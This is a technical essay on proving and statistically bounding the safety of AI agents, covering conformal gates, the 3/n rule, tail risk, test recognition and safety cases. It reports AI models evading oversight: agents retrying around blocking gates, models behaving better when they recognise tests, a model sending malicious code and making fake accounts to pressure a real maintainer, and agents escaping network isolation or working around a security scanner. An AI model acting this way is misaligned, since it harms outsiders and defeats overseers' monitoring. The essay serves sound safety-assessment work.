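Ray also looked for this effect in a real AI agent by running 389 tasks both with and without a gate. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the figures were 29 and 22, so the new attacks offset most of those the gate prevented. Ray takes the new attacks as proof that blocking changes behaviour, but some of the differences may be chance if the agent's responses vary from run to run.

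Moon and Varshney's proof allows for any action the agent might take, including a response to a block. Online conformal prediction also works for any sequence, and a sequential test treats the agent's reactions as part of the stream. Split conformal prediction can lose its guarantee if the calibration cases were collected without a gate, because retries may look different from first attempts.

Even a correct miss rate can be misleading if the agent keeps trying. At a 5% miss rate, an agent that makes ten independent attempts at the same violation has about a 40% chance of getting at least one past the gate. Ray recommends paired runs with and without the gate, and reporting whether the agent can see that the gate blocked it. The agent may respond differently each time the company changes the threshold, so the company would need to repeat the runs.

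### Models that recognise tests

A bound calibrated on test cases applies after deployment only if the test and deployment cases are exchangeable. A model that behaves better when it detects that it is being tested breaks this assumption, even if the tasks are the same.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Unlike in Anthropic's own incidents, the access was deliberate. The model submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

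AISI then built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common such behaviour was. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason the models gave in their reasoning when they did not:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
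|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

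The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often than it did, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was testing their alignment (whether they would act as intended). Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot confidently attribute the lower attack rates to better alignment, because the models may have become better at recognising tests.

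The newer Claude models attacked less in these scenarios, but the results do not establish how often the same models would attack when they do not suspect a test. If a model recognises 95% of tests and never attacks in those, a measured attack rate of 0.3% means that it attacks in 6% of the tests it does not recognise. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 0.3% estimate more precise without revealing the 6% rate.

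The improvement may still be real. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate evaluation, which suggests that training contributed. But a model might recognise that evaluation as a test too.

The pattern doesn't extend to every developer. Among the OpenAI models, attack rates rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and again to GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5's attack rate of zero is less reassuring than it looks, because the model mostly cited practical obstacles, which might be absent in other settings.

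Recognizing a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that correctly believes nobody can be hurt may do things it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating attacks in such runs as important evidence of a problem, because Mythos 5 had also described its targets as simulated when it attacked a real person.

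Asking a model what it would do is no substitute for observing it. The researchers replayed the original incident with up to 16 added pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. When asked directly, Mythos 5 increasingly agreed that an attack would harm someone, but it still attacked in every run they observed. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

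Different tests of the same models also give different results. In Anthropic's simulation of a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved in similar ways about 30% of the time. AISI measured rates of 1% and 0.3% for those two newer models. The scenarios and definitions of harm differ, so both sets of figures may be correct. But if the rate can change this much between two simulations, a company has little reason to expect either figure to match the rate in its own deployment.

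Reweighting the test cases would not solve this, because it assumes that the model responds to the same input in the same way in tests and in use. Leong's weights often collapsed even under simpler shifts. Random audits of real actions are more promising. If the office assistant cannot tell which releases its auditors will read, the 500 they choose each day are exchangeable with the 9,365 they leave unread, whatever the assistant has learned about tests. But the auditors would be measuring harm that has already happened, so this works only where the company can tolerate some violations.

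## Whether bounds on average error say anything about rare, severe harm

Random audits can show how often the office assistant leaks a customer's details, but they are no help with a harm so severe that it must not happen even once, such as wiring the payroll to a fraudster. Critics of statistical guarantees object that an error rate counts an indiscreet email and a ruinous payment as one violation each, and that no feasible amount of data can establish the tiny probabilities that matter for such harms.

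Suppose one violation in 1,000 is ruinous, so that the assistant proposes a ruinous one every ten days. A gate could miss all of these and still have an overall miss rate of 5%, because they make up only 0.1% of violations.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which looks at AI from an insurer's perspective, finds signs that incidents per unit of use are falling while the largest loss from a single incident is rising. In 2022 the well-known case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google, claiming that false statements in Google's AI search results had lost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. If both trends continue, rare events could account for most of the expected loss.

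Defenders reply that having a measured limit on frequent failures is better than only hoping that rare ones won't happen. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, point out that AI regulations require acceptable risk without defining it numerically. They want regulators to set a maximum failure probability, as aviation authorities do, and developers to show statistically that they meet it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that safety tests can support only some claims, and that a laboratory can calculate which ones before running the test.

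### The 3/n rule

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance that n trials are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. For small p, that is

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Kaur credits the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

About 300 trials without a failure therefore support a limit of 1% on the failure rate, and a limit of one in a million requires about 3 million such trials. The office assistant takes 300 days to propose that many actions, and auditors who read 500 a day would need 16 years to check them. At a rate of one in a million, the assistant would still fail once every 100 days on average.

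More generally, to show that failures happen less than once in a given period, a company has to observe about three times that period without a failure. Showing that they happen less than once in ten years takes about thirty years of failure-free operation. A hundred companies using the same assistant could collect that much in under four months, but only if their offices are similar enough for the results to be pooled.

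Conformal calibration has its own minimum, which forced Ray's gates to block everything at a 5% target. For a target of α, the number of calibration cases n must satisfy

n ≥ 1/α − 1

The table shows how long the company would take to collect enough violations, if auditors labelled every one:

| Target miss rate | Labelled cases needed | All violations (100 a day) | Ruinous violations (one every ten days) |
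|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 5 hours | 190 days |
| 1% | 99 | 1 day | 2.7 years |
| 0.1% | 999 | 10 days | 27 years |
| One in a million | 999,999 | 27 years | 27,000 years |

These figures are for a guarantee that averages over calibration sets. A guarantee with 95% confidence takes about three times as long.

A test with no failures can be strong evidence about more common failures. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose an assessor thinks a model's failure rate on such prompts is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. If the model passes all 520, the probability that the rate is 1% drops from 50% to about 7%. But if the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the probability of the higher one drops only to 44%. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough to test for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

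Skilled attackers can provide more evidence per attempt than a fixed list of prompts. In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, an attack campaign has a 90% chance of provoking harm from an unsafe model and a 10% chance from a safe one. One failed campaign is then as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts in the harder comparison above. However, the assessor has to know both percentages, and the 90% may be unattainable against a well-hidden fault. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that if only a tiny share of inputs triggers the bad behaviour, testers need many more queries than one divided by that share, whether or not they adapt their questions. In theory, examining the model's internal states can get round this limit.

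### A billion hours without failure

Butler and Finelli (1993) examined this problem in aviation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight, which gives an average time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

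Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined models that predict reliability from the rate at which testers find and fix bugs. They extrapolated from six real programs to the same one-in-a-billion target. Finding just the last bug that had to be fixed to reach it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

The paper identifies an exception for systems that receive few inputs and run quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 1.3 years. An AI agent that makes one critical decision a day might qualify if engineers could simulate those decisions realistically.

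Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a period of clean operation should lead someone to expect. For an observer with no prior opinion, they derive

chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the number of clean hours so far. After 100 clean days, the office assistant would have a 50% chance of another 100 and a 9% chance of another 1,000.

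A more confident forecast has to come from prior belief. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, a tester with 1,000 hours who wants to show that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours would essentially have to believe it already. A developer's good record adds little, because even after ten successes in ten projects, their formula gives the next project a 1 in 12 chance of falling short.

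Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their basic message still held, although they had never meant to set one numerical limit for all systems. Cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but relying on these tests requires more trust in the simulator and the program that marks the results. That trust is seriously in doubt for AI agents that behave differently when they recognise a simulation.

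### Weighting errors by severity

A company can address the complaint about typos and catastrophes by giving each error a cost. Conformal risk control already allows this.

Suppose a missed violation usually costs $100 but can cost up to $1 million, and the company wants an expected loss of at most $10 per violation. The method adds one worst-case loss to the calibration total, so the company needs at least 1,000,000/10 − 1 = 99,999 labelled violations, or about 1,000 days' worth. The limit works out to about $1,000 a day, which would still permit a million-dollar loss every 1,000 days. Weighting misses by cost lets the company bound its expected loss, but it requires more data. The company also has to put a dollar value on each harm and know the largest possible loss.

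Other methods control the tail of the loss distribution instead of the mean. A common measure of the tail is the average loss in the worst 10% or 1% of cases. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) applies conformal methods to tail risk in language models, and *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (2026) does so for planning.

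Tail measures need even more data. If the average loss in the worst 1% of violations must stay below 5% of the maximum, a maximum loss may occur in at most one violation in 2,000. Establishing this by the 3/n rule takes about 6,000 violations with no maximum loss.

If the calibration data contain no severe losses, a method may calculate that no reserve is needed. *Conformal Risk Sharing* (2026), which calibrates how much each member of a group should set aside for losses, reports that the calculated reserve can be zero for members with no recent losses. It therefore imposes a minimum of 1% of the median nonzero loss, chosen as an operational requirement.

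Another option is to fit a curve to the tail and use its shape to estimate how much worse the unseen cases could be. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) tested this on the toxicity scores of four language models. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to make its tail much heavier, raising the estimated shape parameter by 0.28. That estimate used only 100 extreme responses, and with 30,000 prompts the difference shrank to 0.009.

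All four models also seemed to have heavy tails at first, but only because the scores could not exceed 1. After Zhou converted the scores to an unbounded scale, the tails turned out to be light. The pilot had passed the standard test of fit, so a company could easily have reported heavy tails that did not exist.

### Forecasting from near misses

Tests are more informative if they measure how close each input came to causing a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) does this with the elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces the harmful behaviour. A prompt that produced a refusal may have an elicitation probability of one in a million or one in ten, and that difference matters when a model answers billions of prompts.

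They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and assume that the highest scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. In a simplified example for the office assistant, the line might give these chances of a leak:

| Number of emails | Chance that the riskiest one causes a leak | Source |
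|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in emails reduces the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4 to 2.7 to 1.8. Without having seen a serious leak, the company would learn that one is likely to become a practical problem.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the numbers of prompts they tried, 34% of forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. The test and deployment prompts came from the same source, so the experiment did not test distribution shift or attackers who adapt.

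The main later test, by Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, was less favourable. They applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example with 250 test prompts and 2,050 deployment prompts, it was too low by a factor of about 60, although they chose that example to illustrate a large error.

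Schwarzer and Niekum note that the forecast assumes that the tail stays straight on the chosen scale and that the test includes the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. They built a game in which 0.32% of prompts were unusually effective at extracting a password. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The forecast was therefore usually based only on ordinary prompts. The same problem would arise if a ruinous payment depended on an unusual kind of fraud.

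Their solution is to fine-tune the model until the forecast works. This reduced the squared forecast error in the password game by a factor of about 60. A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced it by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts. But a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. When they trained without a safeguard against this, forecasts improved while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

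Measuring elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead sample from a version of the model they altered to be unsafe, and correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful response, that response counts as a thousandth of a harmful response. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's internals and works well only if the altered model produces the same kinds of harm as the original.

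Angell and colleagues also showed that testing each request only once can miss many harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. Some of these may be mistakes by the AI judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, that alone would cause 63% of requests to be flagged at least once. The same judge flagged only 18% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so its error rate was probably lower than that.

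They report that forecasts based on their estimates accurately predicted the worst case on unseen requests. But they also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift a request's probability by several orders of magnitude, so accurate forecasts require a representative set of wordings.

The statistical test that Levy and Perl recommend to regulators extrapolates too. It makes small random changes to an input, records the model's highest confidence in a wrong answer each time, and fits a normal distribution to the results. For networks of 300 neurons, its estimates were within 1% of the exact failure probabilities. That is reassuring if the permitted failure rate is a few per cent, but much less so if it is one in a billion, as aviation requires. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the normal distribution does not always fit, and the test does not cover deliberate attacks.

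### Harm that builds up over several steps

An average over individual actions can also understate how often tasks cause harm. Suppose an assistant takes 20 actions in every task, and one of them leaks a customer's file. Just 5% of its actions are harmful, even though every task causes a leak. Judging each action separately may miss the leak, because reading the file, copying it into a note and emailing the note can each look harmless.

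*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies conformal risk control to complete runs of a task, called episodes. The method replays recorded episodes and stops each one at the first action whose risk score exceeds a threshold. A ledger records whether any harm on a predefined list occurred before that point, and harm stays on the ledger even if the agent later repairs it. The method then picks the loosest threshold that satisfies the conformal risk control rule, counting each harmful episode as a loss of 1.

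The gate hands control to a person or an isolated environment after its first block, so the agent cannot try something else. This avoids the problem Ray found with gates that let the agent continue.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on 984 episodes for each of two models with 14 billion parameters, using half for calibration. For comparison, they also calibrated a gate on the share of harmful actions. That gate met its target, but in three of the four settings shown it allowed as much harm as having no gate (13.3% of episodes for one model and 22.5% for the other). Gates calibrated on whole episodes kept average harm within the budget, but at strict budgets they did so by stopping almost every episode.

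G-CARB also selects which earlier actions to give the risk scorer by tracing how private data reached the proposed action. This selection increased the share of tasks completed at intermediate budgets, but a random selection of the same size did about as well.

The method changes the unit that the guarantee applies to, so the minimum sample size is counted in the new unit. With 492 calibration episodes, the company cannot set a budget below 0.2%. If the assistant leaked one customer record in each of many tasks, the company might prefer to count harm per day. But a year would then provide only 365 episodes, too few for any budget below 0.27%. The guarantee also covers only the harms on the list, and again holds on average over calibration sets.

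### Using the most cautious plausible theory

People can foresee a disaster that has never happened because they have a theory of what would cause it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to bound the probability of harm from each action.

Suppose a supplier emails new bank details and the assistant proposes a payment. On the evidence so far, the email is 99% likely to be genuine and 1% likely to be fraudulent. The payment has a 0.1% chance of causing harm if the email is genuine and a 95% chance if it is fraudulent. The average chance of harm is about 1%, so a gate that limits the average to 5% would allow the payment. Bengio and colleagues propose a gate that uses the highest estimate from any plausible theory, which here is 95%, so it would block the payment.

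To decide which theories are plausible, they rank them by probability given the data. A theory stays on the list if its probability is at least a share c of the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. The bound holds at all times, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

c < δ × (initial probability of the true theory)

The proof uses the same argument as Ville's inequality. The chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δ times its initial value is at most δ. If it never falls that far, and c is below that level, the true theory stays on the list and the highest estimate is at least as high as the true risk. For 95% confidence, if the true theory started at 10%, c must be below 0.5%, and the fraud theory in the example would stay on the list.

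This bound avoids the 3/n rule because it doesn't require a record of past failures, clean trials, or independent data. It does require that the true theory was on the list from the start, with an initial probability that the company can bound from below. If the fraudster uses a scheme that none of the theories describes, the guarantee doesn't apply. A company can include less likely theories by lowering c, but almost any action is dangerous according to some theory.

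Bengio and colleagues saw this trade-off in a simulated game where an agent chose repeatedly among ten actions and an explosion ended the game if a reward was too high. With a low c, there were few explosions, but the gate rejected almost every action. Explosions were frequent when c was close to 1. At intermediate values of c, the gate did about as well as one that used the average over theories.

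Risk also accumulates over many actions, even when the risk of each action is limited. In the same game, a 10% limit per action would allow a 93% chance of an explosion over 25 actions. For the office assistant, a limit of one in a million per action would allow a 97% chance of harm within a year.

The theories must also distinguish harm from records of harm. A theory that predicts harm and a theory that predicts records of harm fit the data equally well until some harm goes unrecorded. After that, the data favour the theory that predicts records, which is the wrong one. Bengio and colleagues list further unsolved problems, including how to calculate the probabilities for realistic theories and how to stop an agent from exploiting errors in the estimates.

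### Where a proof escapes the sampling limit

A proof that the assistant's software pays only approved accounts rules out unapproved payments, however rarely the model would attempt one, and engineers need no examples of such attempts. A proof avoids the sampling limit in this way when the harm is exactly defined and happens entirely within the software that the proof covers.

But the approved account might belong to a fraudster. To rule that out, the proof would need a world model, and the uncertainty would then lie in that model. Littlewood and Strigini made this point in 1993. If engineers estimate the world model's error rate from observations, the 3/n rule applies again. As calculated earlier, guaranteeing one day without harm at 99% requires an error rate of about one in a million per action. Establishing that rate would take 3 million observed actions with no modelling errors.

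Even so, a proof supports a different kind of claim from a clean test. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini described a proof as evidence for a "probability of perfection", the probability that a system has no relevant fault. This probability is especially useful for systems that run for a long time, because with even a small known failure rate, the chance of at least one failure keeps growing. If the company is 99% sure that the payment rule holds in the deployed system, the chance of an unapproved payment is at most 1%, whether over a day or thirty years.

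The 99% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. By the 3/n rule, the company would need about 300 proofs of comparable systems, all of which had held up in use, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such proofs fail.

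## How the three kinds of evidence are used in safety assessment

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its top claim is usually too broad to test, so its writers split it into narrower claims until they have evidence for each one. For the office assistant, "acceptably safe" might become three claims: few violations get out, none of them is ruinous, and the company notices quickly if either of the first two claims stops being true.

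A proof can support a claim about software with an exact specification, such as the claim that every action reaches the gate. A calibrated bound can support a claim about an error that people can label and count. A claim that a company will notice and respond to failures needs a monitor, because the company has to find out when the assumptions behind its proofs and bounds no longer hold.

The case must also explain why evidence about a component matters for the whole system. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that good benchmark results for one model do not establish that the system containing it behaves correctly. They also argue that even a formally verified property of a model is useful only once someone has connected it to what the whole system must do.

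### An assessment of the office assistant

The company could build its case in three steps, each with its own assumptions:

| Step | What it supports | Assumptions it adds | Evidence against them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove that every action passes the gate | Nothing takes effect without a gate decision | The proof covers every route to the outside world, and the company runs the version it verified | A payment or email with no gate record |
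| Calibrate the miss rate at 5% | An average of 5 released violations a day | New violations are exchangeable with the labelled ones, and 1% of proposals are violations | A new policy, tool or kind of attack |
| Run a betting test on random releases | A release error rate below a chosen limit, with 95% confidence | Auditors recognise violations and choose cases without regard to content | Auditors who disagree about the same release |

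The first step uses a containment proof, which covers only the routes it lists. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes how OpenAI's models got around controls that were supposed to cut them off from the internet in July 2026. The models reached the internet through an internal service for fetching software packages. They also wrote files to this service, which let supposedly isolated agents leave each other messages. A proof that left the service out of its model of the system would have been valid but would not have prevented the breach.

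The company can check for missing routes by comparing its mail server and bank records with the gate's log daily. Nobody has to judge whether an action was harmful, and one unmatched payment is enough to refute the claim. Without such checks, a gap in coverage can last a long time. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier related to chemical and biological weapons.

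In the second step, the gate misses an average of 5% of the day's 100 violations, or five a day and about 1,800 a year. If each violation has an independent 5% chance of getting through, between one and ten will do so on about 98% of days. Calibration does not cover the number of proposed violations, so if 3% of proposals were violations instead of 1%, the same miss rate would release 15 a day on average.

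The calibration cases must also include violations that the gate would release. The simplest way to ensure this is to label a random sample of all proposals, blocked or not. But if auditors read 500 proposals a day, they will find only about five violations, so collecting 999 will take about 200 days.

For the third step, the company needs a limit well below 5%, because the assistant would meet a 5% limit even without a gate. It could choose 0.1%, or about ten released violations a day. With a bet of 0.5, each clean release multiplies the evidence by 1.0005 and each violation multiplies it by 0.5005. If the true rate is 0.05%, the evidence typically takes about 20,000 audited releases to reach 20. The auditors can reuse their sample of proposals, because about 493 of the 500 sampled each day will be releases, so the test will take about 41 days.

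This test does not depend on exchangeability. If attackers change their methods after calibration, the second step's figure may be wrong, but the third step's guarantee still holds. The test also detects a rise in the number of proposed violations, but cannot distinguish that from a rise in the miss rate.

The company still has to argue separately that five violations a day are acceptable. It also needs another barrier against ruinous violations, because it can't collect enough data to bound their rate. For example, it could verify that the system enforces a rule requiring a second person's approval for payments above a certain size.

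### Why the bounds cannot simply be added

The gate misses 5% of violations, and the test has a 5% chance of producing a false certificate. These percentages measure different things, so adding them is meaningless and doesn't show that the assistant is about 90% safe.

The 5% miss rate is also an average over calibration sets, so it implies little about a gate calibrated on one of them. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20 times its average, which here is 100%. At 95% confidence, the average alone therefore establishes only that the gate does not miss every violation.

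If the labelled violations are independent draws, the stricter threshold described earlier gives the company a much better guarantee. The company can then say with 95% confidence that this gate's miss rate is at most 5%. This is the same kind of statement as the sequential test's certificate, so the two chances of error can be added. Both statements hold together with at least 90% confidence, even if their errors are related. For 95% confidence overall, the company could allow each statement a 2.5% chance of error.

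A long-run bound from online conformal prediction cannot be added to this sum. The bound holds with certainty if its assumptions do, but a gate can satisfy it and still miss every violation in a given afternoon. The online method also keeps changing the threshold, so the guarantee for the fixed threshold no longer applies to the gate in use. A betting test can handle a changing threshold, but its certificate covers only releases made under past thresholds.

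The assumptions behind the proof also have no statistical error rate. Engineers may be 99% sure that they have listed every route to the outside world, but that figure is a judgement, and so is any overall probability calculated from it. Zheng and colleagues list combining different kinds of evidence among the open research challenges.

### When to recalibrate or stop

A safety case written at launch goes out of date. In 2015 Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, which link claims to data from the running system so that engineers can revise the argument as conditions change. Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed a version for frontier AI in 2024. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, uses safety performance indicators in a similar way. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses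 the threshold, engineers can no longer rely on that claim.

For the office assistant, the company could agree on these responses in advance:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| An outside action has no gate record | Stop all outside actions, because the proof no longer describes the system |
| The screening model returns no valid score | Block the action until it does |
| Auditors find a ruinous violation | Stop all actions of that kind and investigate |
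| The sequential test raises an alarm | Send more actions to people, find the cause and recalibrate |
| The policy, model or tools change | Recalibrate before the change takes effect |
| Scores drift, but labels show no more errors than before | Label more cases |

The sequential alarm is slow. Suppose the company bets that the release error rate has doubled from the 0.1% limit to 0.2%. If the rate does rise to 0.2%, the assistant will release about 20 violations a day. The audits will typically take 16 days to raise an alarm, by which time the assistant will have released more than 300 violations. The alarm is useful as a backstop, but the company should not wait for it when it already knows something has changed.

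Recalibration is also slow. Twenty days of auditing provide about 99 new violations, which is enough to calibrate for a 5% target miss rate, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. The company needs a fallback until recalibration is complete. Zheng and colleagues recommend the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor tracks a capable but unverified controller and switches control to a simpler, verified one when something goes wrong. The office equivalent might be a queue in which people approve each action.

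The company also has to be able to stop the assistant quickly. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot by using a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and people began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the task. The office assistant would take about 1,000 actions in that time. OpenAI now has a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, in which time the assistant would take about four actions.

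In another incident, OpenAI found that a long-running model had worked around a security scanner through steps that could each look acceptable. The model openly described what it was doing. OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment and rebuilt its monitoring to follow whole sequences of actions. The office company should likewise treat this kind of evasion as a reason to stop, even if every action passed the gate.

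### Published combinations of proof and statistics

Researchers have joined the two kinds of evidence more closely than the office assessment does. They let the statistics supply something that a proof would otherwise have to assume:

| Combination | What the data establish | What the proof or fixed rules establish | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with a bound on perception errors | How large the errors usually are | Safe behaviour for every error up to that size | The robot enters conditions unlike the recorded ones |
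| Shield built from recorded data | A range of plausible world models | Safe behaviour in every model in the range | The environment changes |
| Certified revision of a rule | The new rule holds often enough | Protected parts of the rule stay in place | The process changes after the rule takes effect |

In the robot example, a neural network estimates the distance to obstacles, and engineers want to prove that the controller avoids them. They can't prove that the network's estimates are accurate, so they measure its errors. Suppose they record 99 runs, note the largest error in each, and find that the 95th smallest of these is 40 centimetres. If they then prove that the controller avoids obstacles whenever errors stay within 40 centimetres, a new run exchangeable with the recorded ones will be safe with probability at least 95%.

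Using the largest error in each run is important because a separate 5% limit for each step would guarantee little about a whole run of, for example, 200 time steps. To guarantee 95% for that run by adding up the per-step limits, the engineers would need a limit of 0.025% per step. That takes at least 3,999 recorded runs, compared with 19 when each run has one score.

The guarantee can fail if the controller changes what the robot sees, just as a gate can change what an agent proposes next. For example, a controller that drives closer to walls than the one used for the recordings may cause larger errors. Zheng and colleagues point to bounds that vary with the robot's state, so a proof can allow for larger errors in harder conditions. They suggest writing these bounds, and the conditions under which they should hold, into a contract between the network and the rest of the system. If a condition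 fails, the network should report that its answer is unknown or degraded so the rest of the system can respond.

Shields, which block actions that could lead to harm, address a different weakness of proofs, the need to trust one world model. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) cites work by Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, who build shields from a fixed set of recorded data and obtain a high-confidence safety guarantee. Roughly, the data narrow down the possible world models, and the shield has to be safe in all that remain.

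Lanotte's method, published in September 2026, concerns the rules that a monitor checks. Suppose the office monitor checks that at least 90% of payments receive a confirmation within five hours. If the bank slows down, the monitor will raise constant alarms, and someone will have to update the rule. An AI model could suggest the change, but it might remove the alarms by making the rule too weak.

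In this method, a program with fixed logic decides whether to accept the AI's suggested revision. The designer marks some parts of the rule as protected. For example, if the part covering large payments is protected, a revision can extend the rule to other payments but cannot exempt large ones. The program also rejects any time limit or success rate outside a range the designer has fixed.

A bad revision can satisfy these restrictions and still look good on average. If 50 of 1,000 payments are large and only those go unconfirmed, the overall success rate is 95%, above the required 90%, even though the rule fails for every large payment. Lanotte therefore requires separate statistical evidence for the protected cases. All of this evidence must come from cases that arose after the AI chose its suggestion, because the AI may have picked a suggestion that happened to fit the old data.

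The method also limits the chance of ever accepting a revision that lacks statistical support. To keep that chance within 5% however many suggestions the AI makes, the company could allow a 2.5% chance of error for the first suggestion, 1.25% for the second, and so on. The tests were synthetic and used a simple trained model that ranked suggestions by overall success and was not given the rate for protected cases.

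Another rule prevents revisions from excusing past failures. A payment that waited six hours under a five-hour limit remains a failure even if the company later extends the limit to eight hours. Lanotte's statistical bound covers only the cases collected before the revision took effect. Applying it to later cases requires assuming that conditions remain stable, so the company would still need to monitor payments under the new limit.

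### What AI developers do now

OpenAI began moving towards safety cases in autumn 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expects that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. The framework is still in progress.

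OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. OpenAI reviews the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. During research the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It tests the isolation by having its strongest models repeatedly try to break out. These tests can find overlooked escape routes but cannot rule out others.

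Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is closer to a complete safety case. The August report breaks its conclusion about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, into eight claims and many smaller ones. Much depends on the first claim, that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, because if models could plan harmful actions without leaving evidence, the lack of such evidence would mean little.

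Part of the argument concerns harm that people could still reverse. Anthropic expects that a misaligned model would make several harmful attempts, many of them where the company is watching, and that monitors would catch at least one and staff would then respond. If monitors had an independent 50% chance of catching each attempt, all ten of ten attempts would go unnoticed about once in 1,000 times. But if half of all methods were invisible to the monitors and the model kept using one method, it would escape detection half the time, however many attempts it made.

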